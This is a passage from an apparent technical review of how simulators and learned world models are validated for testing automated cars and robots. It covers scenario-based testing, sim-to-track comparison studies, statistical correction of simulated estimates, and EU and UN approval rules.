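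One of the published scores is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. It doesn't pair each generated image with a real one from the same state, so a model that drew every pedestrian convincingly but half a metre too far from the kerb could score very well. NVIDIA's report is therefore right to say that using the models to train or evaluate controllers needs separate validation.

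### Rare events

Developers want world models largely for situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. A model learned from recordings is also likely to be least accurate in these situations. Training reduces the average error, and if a situation appears in one clip in a million, even a large error on it barely affects the average.

Waymo replies that its model doesn't learn only from its own cars. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that Genie 3 first learned from a huge, varied collection of videos and was then trained further to produce lidar data as well. The videos may include many tornadoes even though the fleet may never have met one. This is a good argument about appearance, but it is weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos don't show how laser pulses return from flying debris, and weaker still for how a car handles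 in such wind.

The published evidence consists mostly of demonstrations. Waymo describes the output as high-fidelity, but The Decoder notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The evidence that world models can find faults is better. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study of two-armed robots as showing that failures found in a world model carry over to the real world. That is a good reason to search for failures in these models, but it doesn't show that a controller that doesn't fail in the model is safe.

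Waymo's cars have also had trouble with hazards much more ordinary than a tornado. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses two Waymo recalls within two months. The May recall covered about 3,800 cars that might fail to avoid flooded roads, and the June recall covered 3,871 that might enter closed construction zones on fast roads and keep driving at speed. The commentary argues that such scenes must already have been in Waymo's training system, and that familiar scenes can cause new failures when they combine with a particular speed, traffic flow or temporary sign. It doesn't blame the world model, since the car may have missed the closure, or may have seen it but given priority to avoiding something else. Realistic images of construction zones would help testers find the second fault only if the simulated traffic also forced the car to choose between respecting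 the closure and avoiding something else.

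## Scenario-based testing and how often its results hold on the track

A simulator produces a closed lane next to fast traffic only if someone specifies that combination. Testers of self-driving cars usually do this through scenario-based testing, in which they describe a situation, choose a range for each of its details, and run many specific versions of it. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces the method to PEGASUS, a German research project.

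### From a sentence to a test

In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report for the British organisation Zenzic, Zhang describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car moves into our lane from the next one and brakes". A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value so a computer can run it. Some engineers add an abstract level between the functional and logical levels, where they write the description in a formal language.

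Fei, Andersson and Tingberg ran a cut-in of this kind at Volvo Cars and describe it in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The table shows their values next to made-up ranges that an engineer could have drawn them from.

| Parameter | Logical scenario (illustrative) | Concrete scenario (Volvo) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's speed | 20–80 km/h | 30 km/h |
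| Other car's speed | 10–80 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Other car's braking | 0–6 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Gap when it starts to move over | 10–80 m | 60 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–10 s | 10 s |
| Road | straight, or a bend of radius 140 m or more | straight |

The list has no parameter for grip, so every test drawn from it uses whatever grip the simulator assumes.

### Choosing which versions to run

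To see how the methods of choosing tests differ, suppose that the other car keeps a constant speed, and that the simulated car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the gap is d metres and the cars are closing at v metres per second, the smallest gap is

d − 0.5v − v²/12.

The rule is that the gap must always be at least 2 m, so the robustness value is this number minus 2.

The simplest method is random sampling. If the engineer draws d uniformly from 10 to 60 m and v uniformly from 0 to 15 m/s, about 9% of the tests break the rule. That figure depends on the ranges and isn't a crash rate for real traffic, where drivers seldom cut in 10 m ahead of a much faster car.

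Coverage measures how much of the logical scenario the tests have reached. An engineer can split each parameter's range into ten intervals and count the combinations tested, but six parameters give a million combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that, for any two parameters, every pair of their intervals occurs in some test. This can take as few as a hundred or so tests, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three parameters have unusual values at once.

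Falsification is a search for the test with the lowest robustness value. An optimiser might start with a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, where the value is about 25. Changing these to 25 m and 12 m/s lowers it to 5, and shortening the gap to 15 m lowers it to −5, which is a failure. An engineer could find this failure by hand with two parameters, but with twenty the search saves a great deal of work. The search produces a list of failures but doesn't measure how often they would occur in traffic.

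Importance sampling estimates that frequency when crashes are rare. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is close and fast enough for a crash to be possible, and that 1% of those cut-ins end in one. The crash rate is then one in a million, and ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to produce ten crashes. If engineers simulate only the dangerous cut-ins, 1,000 runs produce about ten crashes. They then multiply the 1% by 1/10,000 to allow for how rare such cut-ins are. In general, if traffic produces the parameter values x with probability density f(x) and the engineers draw them with density g(x), a crash at x counts as f(x)/g(x) crashes, and the estimated rate is

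(sum of f(x)/g(x) over all crashes) / (number of runs).

The method needs traffic data to estimate f. It also needs g to be above zero wherever a crash can happen, because the estimate misses crashes in regions that the engineers never sample. Choosing g well requires some idea of where the controller fails. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses a method by Feng and colleagues that builds a library of critical tests with a stand-in model of the automated car, based on human driving data. Fremont, Kim and colleagues point out that such a model may not capture the subtleties of software that relies on machine learning.

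All of these methods support the coverage premise, because they help engineers find the simulated behaviours that matter, but none provides evidence for the discrepancy premise. Suppose the real car can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet. With a gap of 22 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s, the simulated car stays 4 m clear of the other car, but the real car would need 24 m to match the other car's speed, so it would hit it. The engineers could run every combination of d and v in the simulator without learning this. Zhang treats validating the simulator as a separate task from testing the car, and writes that without comparability to the real world "simulation-based activities carry little meaning".

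### A real car and a dummy pedestrian

Fremont and colleagues tested directly whether simulated verdicts hold on a track. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulator contained a detailed copy of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They wrote it in Scenic, a programming language that describes a scene along with the probabilities of its details, and gave ranges to three parameters:

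- how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts walking (7–15 s)
- how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4–7 m)
- how long the pedestrian hesitates (1–3 s)

The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre. VerifAI, a testing toolkit, drew 1,294 concrete cases from these ranges and computed the robustness of each. About 2% of the cases violated the distance requirement.

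Fremont and colleagues then chose seven cases for the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. Two had failed in simulation. Three had passed with parameter values close to those of failing cases, and two had passed with only safe cases around them.

| Simulated result | Simulated smallest distance (m) | Track runs | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Track runs that broke the rule |
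|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06–6.19 | 2 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58–3.24 | 3 |
| Safe, near failures | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20–7.89 | 0 |
| Safe, near failures | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40–14.38 | 0 |
| Safe, near failures | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94–6.36 | 1 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79–8.50 | 0 |
| Safe | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36–9.00 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of cases that were unsafe in simulation broke the rule, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. This makes simulation useful for choosing track tests, which are slow to run. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs, so trying hundreds of cases in the hope of finding a failure would have taken too long.

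In one run, the smallest distance on the track was 1.94 m, whereas the simulator had predicted 5.85 m. A bound on the discrepancy in smallest distance would therefore have to be at least 3.9 m. None of the five cases that were safe in simulation had a margin of more than 3.45 m, so with such a bound, none of them would show that the real car is safe.

The case with the near miss also had a larger simulated margin than one of the two cases that Fremont and colleagues considered robustly safe. The risk could be seen from how close the case was to failing cases, but not from its margin. In that run and in three of the other five violations, the planning software probably caused the problem by alternating between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. The simulated car used the same software, but small differences in timing can change whether the car yields or overtakes.

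Some of the differences came from the experiment and not the simulator. For example, somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the actual timings. The Skorokhod distance between the real and simulated paths was still between 5 and 11, in units that mix metres and seconds. They concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

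### A small car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (*Mind the Gap!*, 2021) ran far more tests by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11 m indoor track. They tested three neural networks that steered the car from camera images. In normal conditions, each network drove 50 laps without leaving the track, both in the simulator and on the real track.

Stocco and colleagues then degraded the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three networks, this gave 285 pairs of tests, each pair comparing the simulated car with the real one. The failure was equally severe in 165 pairs (58%), worse in simulation in 44 and worse on the real car in 76. The real car failed 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. False alarms were rarer, as the real car passed only about 18 of the nearly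 200 tests that the simulated car had failed (the paper's totals are inconsistent by a case or two).

The results were reversed for adversarial attacks, which add small patterns to each image to push the car off course. The simulated car did worse than the real one in 16 of 36 pairs, and the real car did worse in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images makes the attacks less effective. So even one simulator of one car can understate the effect of blur and exaggerate the effect of attacks, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

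The choice of output also mattered. The distribution of steering angles was statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the track, but the distribution of the car's position in the lane was not. If Stocco and colleagues had compared only the steering angles, the observation premise would have failed and they would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

The study measures simulator error imperfectly because each network had one version trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones, so some of the differences may come from the networks. Results from a toy car at walking pace are also weak evidence about a full-size car, though they can show which kinds of error to look for.

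### Two simulators that disagreed

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, without any physical runs. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in a minimal scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find cases where the two came close together. Borg and colleagues generated 400 scenarios this way in each simulator, then ran each set in the other. They counted a violation when PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in a collision or a near miss.

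| Where the search ran | Where the tests ran again | Violations that recurred | Safe results that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

From the second comparison alone, the simulators would have seemed to agree well. In the first comparison, 106 violations disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and another 45 because PeVi now detected the pedestrian. Decision trees fitted to the two sets of results gave different explanations of when PeVi fails. The only consistent finding was that it fails when the car travels faster than about 72 km/h.

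The study does not show which simulator is closer to reality. But the two professional simulators gave such different results for one pedestrian on an empty road that an engineer should be reluctant to trust the results of either one alone.

### Different verdicts from the same test

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated identical tests in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. The share of tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the rule being checked. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In a second test, the car drove normally in one run, but in the next it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a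 building.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found the same problem in a more recent version of CARLA. Of 220 standard test scenarios, 43.6% gave different verdicts when repeated, and the rule against hitting other vehicles was among the most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, verdicts varied in only 3 scenarios in 1,000, but the driving software and the scenarios were also different.

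Variation between simulated runs can be acceptable. A real car's runs vary too, with distances from 3.40 to 14.38 m in Fremont and colleagues' table, and reachset conformance requires a model that allows for such variation. Engineers choose the variation in such a model to represent something, such as gusts or sensor noise, and can reproduce it by fixing the random seed. But much of the variation in CARLA probably comes from its game engine, which runs many calculations in parallel without a fixed order. This variation doesn't correspond to anything on a road, so there is no reason to expect it to cover what a real car might do.

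It also means that one simulated pass is weak evidence even about what will happen in the simulator. If a test fails in 30% of its runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of recording a pass. Amini and colleagues found considerably more failures when they repeated each test and kept the worst result.

### Closer agreement in Germany and Sweden

Two studies closer to industrial practice report better agreement. *Empirical Simulation Validation* (Hungar, Temme and colleagues, 2023) describes tests from the German research project VVM in which a self-driving research vehicle drove seven scenarios on a proving ground, and the same driving software then ran in simulation. The other vehicle in the simulation replayed its recorded path. The published example is a left turn in front of an oncoming car. In both the real and simulated runs, the research vehicle turned before the oncoming car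 passed and followed nearly the same path, with speeds within 1 m/s of each other.

The researchers call the limit of 1 m/s illustrative, and it would be loose as a safety criterion. A car that is 1 m/s slower than expected for 5 s ends up 5 m behind, possibly still in the path of the oncoming car. The sensor detections also differed between simulation and reality, although the decision did not. The simulated lidar produced too few ghost objects, which are detections of things that aren't there. A real car might brake for one in the middle of a turn.

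Fei and colleagues compared simulation with runs on a Swedish test track in three situations: a stationary vehicle, a cut-in, and a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. They aimed for five track runs of each. For most signals, the correlation between the simulated and measured values was above 0.9. But correlation measures only whether two signals rise and fall together, so it would still be 1 if the simulated gap to the vehicle ahead were always 3 m too large.

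In the cut-in scenario, the typical error was about 2–3% of the signal's typical size for speed, 13–17% for the distance to the other car and 21–23% for acceleration. In one cut-out run, the error in distance reached 44%. Even 15% can be a large error, since it amounts to 6 m when the typical distance is 40 m. Because each figure is an average over the run, it doesn't show the error when the cars are closest.

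The agreement is also partly a product of the method, because Fei and colleagues first adjusted the simulation's starting speeds, the other vehicle's path and the sensor range to match the track data. This is a sensible way to isolate the car's response to a known situation. But the simulated sensors were ideal, reporting every object in view, so the study provides no evidence about perception.

Results may differ between the simulator and the track even when the same software runs in both. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported that a network can behave differently after being converted to run on the car's computer, where delays and memory limits matter.

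### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. A missed hazard, a real failure in a test that the simulated car passed, is more serious because it can kill people. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the result of missed hazards false confidence.

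Falsification tends to produce false alarms because it searches for the lowest simulated margins, which occur where the real car does badly or where the simulator is too pessimistic. Suppose the real margin is 1 m in every test and the simulator's error is equally likely to be +2 m or −2 m. The simulated margins are then 3 m and −1 m, so the search reports only the tests at −1 m, and every reported failure is a false alarm. Training has the opposite bias, as described earlier, because it favours errors that make the controller look good.

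A simulator can hide a hazard by overestimating the safety margin. If the real margin is −1 m and the simulator adds 2 m, the test passes with a margin of 1 m. The search then moves on to tests with lower simulated margins, and nobody has a reason to try this one on the track. A better optimiser doesn't help, because it only improves the search for low margins in the simulator.

Comparing several simulators helps mainly with false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in all three simulators. This filters out failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it also discards any real failure that only one of them can reproduce. It also cannot reveal hazards that all three leave out.

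High overall agreement can be misleading too. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a detailed one and found that they gave the same pass/fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all of this agreement was on passes. When at least one simulator produced a failure, the two agreed only about 4–7% of the time.

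To estimate how many hazards the simulator misses, engineers have to run a random sample of the simulated passes on the real car. None of these studies did this for a full-size car. Fremont and colleagues picked their seven cases by hand, so their 93.3% doesn't apply to the 1,268 or so cases that passed in simulation. If it did, about 85 of them would be unsafe on the track, more than three times the 26 or so found unsafe in simulation.

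Stocco and colleagues offer a way to find some missed hazards with fewer physical tests. They measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated passes, and selected the half of those passes with the highest uncertainty for physical testing. This would have caught 21 of the 25 missed hazards. The other four were among the 44 tests that it would have skipped, a rate of 9%, and the researchers found them only because they ran those tests anyway.

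Random sampling requires many more track runs as hazards become rarer. If one in a thousand scenarios that pass in simulation would fail on the track, engineers need about 3,000 track runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At Fremont and colleagues' pace of about 25 runs a day, this would take eight people 120 days. Statistical methods that combine a few paired runs with many simulated ones can reduce the number of track runs needed to estimate an overall failure rate.

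## Estimating real performance from a simulator whose error has no bound

Engineers can estimate a controller's real performance without a bound on the simulator's error. They run some tests both on the real machine and in simulation, measure how well the results agree, and rely on additional simulated runs only to that extent.

### The corrected estimate

Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds at 82 of 100 real tasks. Engineers repeat the same 100 tasks in simulation, where the robot succeeds at 90. They then simulate 10,000 more tasks of the same kind, and it succeeds at 88% of them. The corrected estimate is

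mean of real runs + mean of the many simulated runs − mean of the paired simulated runs,

which is 82 + 88 − 90 = 80%. The simulated robot did 2 points better on the paired tasks than on the larger set, so those tasks were probably a little easier than usual, and the estimate lowers the real result by 2 points.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the whole procedure were repeated many times. Both simulated means come from the same simulator, with tasks drawn in the same way, so they have the same expected value and their difference is zero on average. That leaves the expected value of the real mean, which is the true success rate. This holds however inaccurate the simulator is. If the simulated robot succeeded at every task, for example, the estimate would be 82 + 100 − 100 = 82%, the same as without a simulator.

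Statisticians have long used this idea, which they call control variates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops it for predictions from machine-learning systems, with confidence intervals that need no assumptions about how the system works.

### What a correlation is worth

A bad simulator can't bias the estimate, but it can make it noisier. Engineers can limit the added noise by multiplying both simulated means by a weight w. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed w.

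With n pairs and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2wρσ_Yσ_F + w²σ_F²)/n.

Here σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them across the pairs. The best weight is w = ρσ_Y/σ_F, which reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²/n. Real runs alone give σ_Y²/n, so using the simulator multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². The table also shows the effect of setting w = 1 when σ_Y = σ_F.

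| Correlation | Variance with the best weight | 100 real runs are then worth | Variance with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 | 140% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1,026 | 10% |

For the warehouse robot, a correlation of 0.8 would shrink the 95% margin of error from about 8 points to about 5. A correlation of 0.3 would save only about 10% of the real runs, and using a weight of 1 at that correlation would make the estimate worse than ignoring the simulator.

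Engineers don't know the best weight in advance, and estimating it from a few pairs adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed results the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100. Mani, Xu and colleagues also warn that using the same pairs to choose the weight and compute the estimate can make the confidence interval too narrow.

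### Tests on cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the weighted estimate to real driving. Its simulator rebuilds recorded drives, so each real run has a simulated partner. The intersection data had 138 pairs and another 781 simulated runs. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. This made the estimate about as precise as one from 807 real runs without simulation. With 781 extra simulated runs, even a perfect correlation can't reduce the variance by more than 85%, but unlimited simulation at a correlation of 0.995 would reduce it by about 99%.

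The simulator's access to a recording of the same drive probably explains much of this correlation. In a second experiment, which measured how closely a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate. They report that matching this variance without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the training pairs. With those pairs counted, it would be closer to 6%.

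Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The method uses a weight of 1 and confidence intervals that are valid for any number of runs. They warn that Sim2Val's intervals lack this guarantee, and in their tests such intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated runs.

The SureSim experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each with a 3D model made from a photograph. One controller had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, 700 extra simulated objects and a correlation of about 0.7 between real and simulated scores, SureSim reduced the width of the confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160. This cut the number of real trials needed by just over 25%.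 For π₀, a general-purpose controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

Leaving out π₀'s hardest starting position eliminated the saving. The real robot then scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, and the correlation fell to −0.05. This is a problem for safety testing because a machine good enough to deploy rarely fails, so its results hardly vary and there is little variation for the simulator to predict.

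The experiment also shows how the estimate can become biased. The extra simulated objects came from public libraries, not from the collection that supplied the real ones. In simulation, π₀ averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula lowers the real average from 0.825 to about 0.78, on the assumption that this difference arose by chance when the real objects were chosen. If the library objects are simply harder, this correction is a mistake. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large enough collection of matching real and simulated objects exists.

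### Ranking controllers

Developers often only need to know which of several controllers is best. They can learn this from a simulator even if it underestimates every controller's success rate by the same amount.

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) present SIMPLER, a set of simulations for estimating how well controllers perform on real robots. It simulates the physics of two real robot-arm set-ups and places photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Across six controllers on one robot's tasks, the average correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.924. Li and colleagues stress that they don't aim to replace real tests.

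The SIMPLER paper also introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, it considers the other controllers that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in success rate, or zero if there are none. It then averages these values over all controllers. Suppose two controllers really succeed 70% and 60% of the time. If the simulator swaps them but ranks a third controller correctly, the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. SIMPLER's average was 0.056.

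Simulated success rates can be sensitive to visual details. One controller never succeeded with the simulated arm's original surface colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after Li and colleagues matched them to the real arm's.

Since 2025, researchers have also ranked controllers in learned world models, which generate the camera images a robot would see. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. Several studies report very close agreement with reality:

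- Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, compared eight controllers in 4,186 generated runs. The correlation with a large real-world benchmark was 0.989.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers with 90 real sessions each. However, its world model received recorded actions, so the controllers never had to react to its mistakes.
- *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used over 1,600 real trials of eight controllers. The ranking was accurate, but the predicted success rates were too low.

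A high correlation can occur alongside large errors, especially when the controllers range from poor to good. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a rival world model that had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best controllers by 12 to 18 points. Those errors matter because developers usually choose between good controllers. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight controllers correctly and was off by at most 7 points, but the comparison was with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

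Overestimating a controller's performance is more dangerous than underestimating it. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline world models tended to show a failed grasp as a success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five real runs per task for each of three controllers. The ranking of controllers can also depend on how much computation the model uses. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models reversed the real order of two controllers when they generated each image in fewer steps.

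*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models and found that following the robot's actions accurately over long runs mattered more than short-term visual realism.

Jeon and colleagues also tested their eight controllers in invented scenes, such as a spacecraft and an underwater station. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with those from the real benchmark, which they say suggests the method could evaluate robots before deployment in such places. But the benchmark was run in ordinary rooms. The correlation shows that the controllers that did better there also did better in the invented scenes, and it would be much the same if the model mispredicted how objects move in a spacecraft.

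### Agreement on averages and on single runs

These correlations between success rates can't go into the variance formula, which needs the correlation between individual runs. For example, a controller might fail at 20% of tasks both on the real robot and in simulation, but at unrelated tasks. The simulator would give the right success rate for every such controller, but the correlation between individual runs would be zero, so the simulator wouldn't reduce the number of real tests needed.

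Predicting the outcome of a single run is much harder than ranking controllers. *WorldLine* (2026) tested how well several world models predict whether a run will succeed, and the best was right 74% of the time. If successes and failures were equally common, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of 0.48, enough to reduce the variance by 23%.

Even with a high correlation between runs, the corrected estimate is only an average over situations like those tested. A tester can't tell from an average of 80% which runs will fail or how badly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on means may miss safety-critical problems. They also note that their analysis assumes a random sample of the situations the machine will meet, while developers often collect extra data on interesting or dangerous ones.

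The pairs must also come from the controller under test. If developers reuse pairs from an earlier release, the correction measures the simulator's error for the old controller, so the estimate may be biased.

### Crashes too rare to appear in the pairs

Human drivers crash 1.86 times per million miles on average, according to *TeraSim* (2025). Suppose an automated car crashes twice per million miles on the road but once per million in its simulator. Engineers make 1,000 paired runs of one mile each and simulate as many more miles as they like. The chance that none of the paired runs contains a real or simulated crash is about 99.7%. Both paired means are then zero, so the corrected estimate (with a weight of 1) equals the simulator's figure, which is half the true rate.

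In the remaining cases, a single crash among the pairs shifts the estimate by 1,000 crashes per million miles. These rare, large corrections make the estimate right on average (unbiased), although almost every individual estimate is wrong.

A high correlation on ordinary runs doesn't show that a simulator will predict collisions. In Luo and colleagues' intersection data, the distance to the nearest vehicle had a standard deviation of about 12 m. If a simulator matched 137 of the 138 runs exactly but predicted a 3 m gap in a run that ended in a collision, its correlation with the data would still be about 0.9998.

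One response is to compare events that are more common than crashes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes testing whether the simulated and real rates of near misses are close enough. In its worked example, a simulator with 45 near misses in 2,000 runs fails the test. After improvements it produces 58, and the testers then make 50,000 runs to get a precise estimate of the rate, 2.83%. The check is sensible, but it supports a claim about crashes only if near misses turn into crashes equally often in simulation and in reality. They may not if the simulator overestimates grip, since a car needs the most grip in the last moments before a collision.

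Another response is to adjust the simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) changes how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until each type of crash occurs about as often as it does in real crash statistics. This makes the traffic around the automated car more realistic, but it can't correct the simulator's errors about the car itself.

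### Compared with a discrepancy bound

A simulator can rate well by correlation and poorly by the discrepancy bound δ, or the reverse. If the simulated gap to a pedestrian is always 3 m too large, the correlation is still 1, so with enough simulation and the right weight the corrected estimate of the average gap is almost exact. But δ is 3 m, which is too large for most safety arguments unless engineers first subtract the offset. Suppose instead that a real car always stops between 1.1 and 1.3 m from the pedestrian and the simulator always gives 1.2 m. The simulated result never varies, so it can't improve the estimate. But δ is 0.1 m, which proves that the car never comes closer than 1.1 m.

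With a standard deviation of 12 m (assuming the distances are in metres), Sim2Val's correlation of 0.995 still leaves a typical error of about 1.2 m in a single run, even after the best linear correction. Such errors largely cancel in an average over 138 runs. But in the stopping example at the start, the simulated car stopped 1.2 m from a pedestrian, and an error of that size in a single run would be enough to close that gap.

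The corrected estimate is much easier to obtain than a worst-case bound, and it's better for comparing releases or estimating how often a robot drops boxes. Engineers can also use the pairs they collected for it to compute a conformal bound, without collecting more. With 138 pairs, there is at most a 1 in 139 chance that a new run from the same distribution will have a larger difference between the real and simulated distances than any they recorded.

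## What regulators and developers accept as evidence for a simulator

The EU and UN rules for self-driving cars require a manufacturer to compare its simulator with reality and justify the remaining differences, but the manufacturer decides how large those differences may be. Developers could use paired simulated and real runs to bound the simulator's error, but neither set of rules requires this.

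### The EU's credibility assessment

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how manufacturers obtain approval for fully automated vehicles. Its original text includes a credibility assessment for simulators, which covers how the manufacturer manages its models, how skilled its staff are, what the models assume, where the data come from, and how well the simulator passes verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the equations describe the real world well enough for their purpose.

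For validation, the manufacturer has to:

1. choose scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions in which it will use the simulator as evidence
2. choose quantities to compare, such as detection rates, positions, speeds or the moment when braking begins
3. choose a statistical measure of agreement and a threshold for it
4. show that the simulator meets the threshold, and that the tolerance is acceptable for the purpose of the test

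The regulation gives no number for any of these steps. A manufacturer could choose correlation as its measure, which doesn't detect constant errors. The manufacturer also supplies the data. It can validate the sensors, the vehicle dynamics and the road environment separately, the integrated system, or both. Separate tests are easier, but they don't show how errors grow once the controller reacts to them.

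Some of the requirements are strict. Simulators with random variation must be able to repeat a run exactly, which would be difficult in the CARLA set-ups whose verdicts change. The validation scenarios must also be enough to show that the simulator will perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios, which no finite set of tests can show without further assumptions.

Numerical errors, such as rounding, must be "sufficiently bounded", which limits how far the program departs from its own equations but not from the real car. The manufacturer must also vary the model's parameters to find out which ones affect the results most, but this can't reveal an effect that has no parameter, such as the drift missing from the simulated cart.

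The rules on uncertainty come closest to the formal argument. The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and carry it through the simulator to see how much the results could vary. If they could vary a lot, the manufacturer must add "proper safety margins". This resembles subtracting 0.5 m from a simulated stopping distance of 1.2 m, except that the manufacturer works out the 0.5 m itself. Uncertainty about the model's structure is the hardest part to estimate. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches, which can reveal only errors the models don't share.

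The approval authority reviews the documents and may choose to run physical tests of the complete tool. It is not allowed to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted worldwide rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are set out in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

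Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

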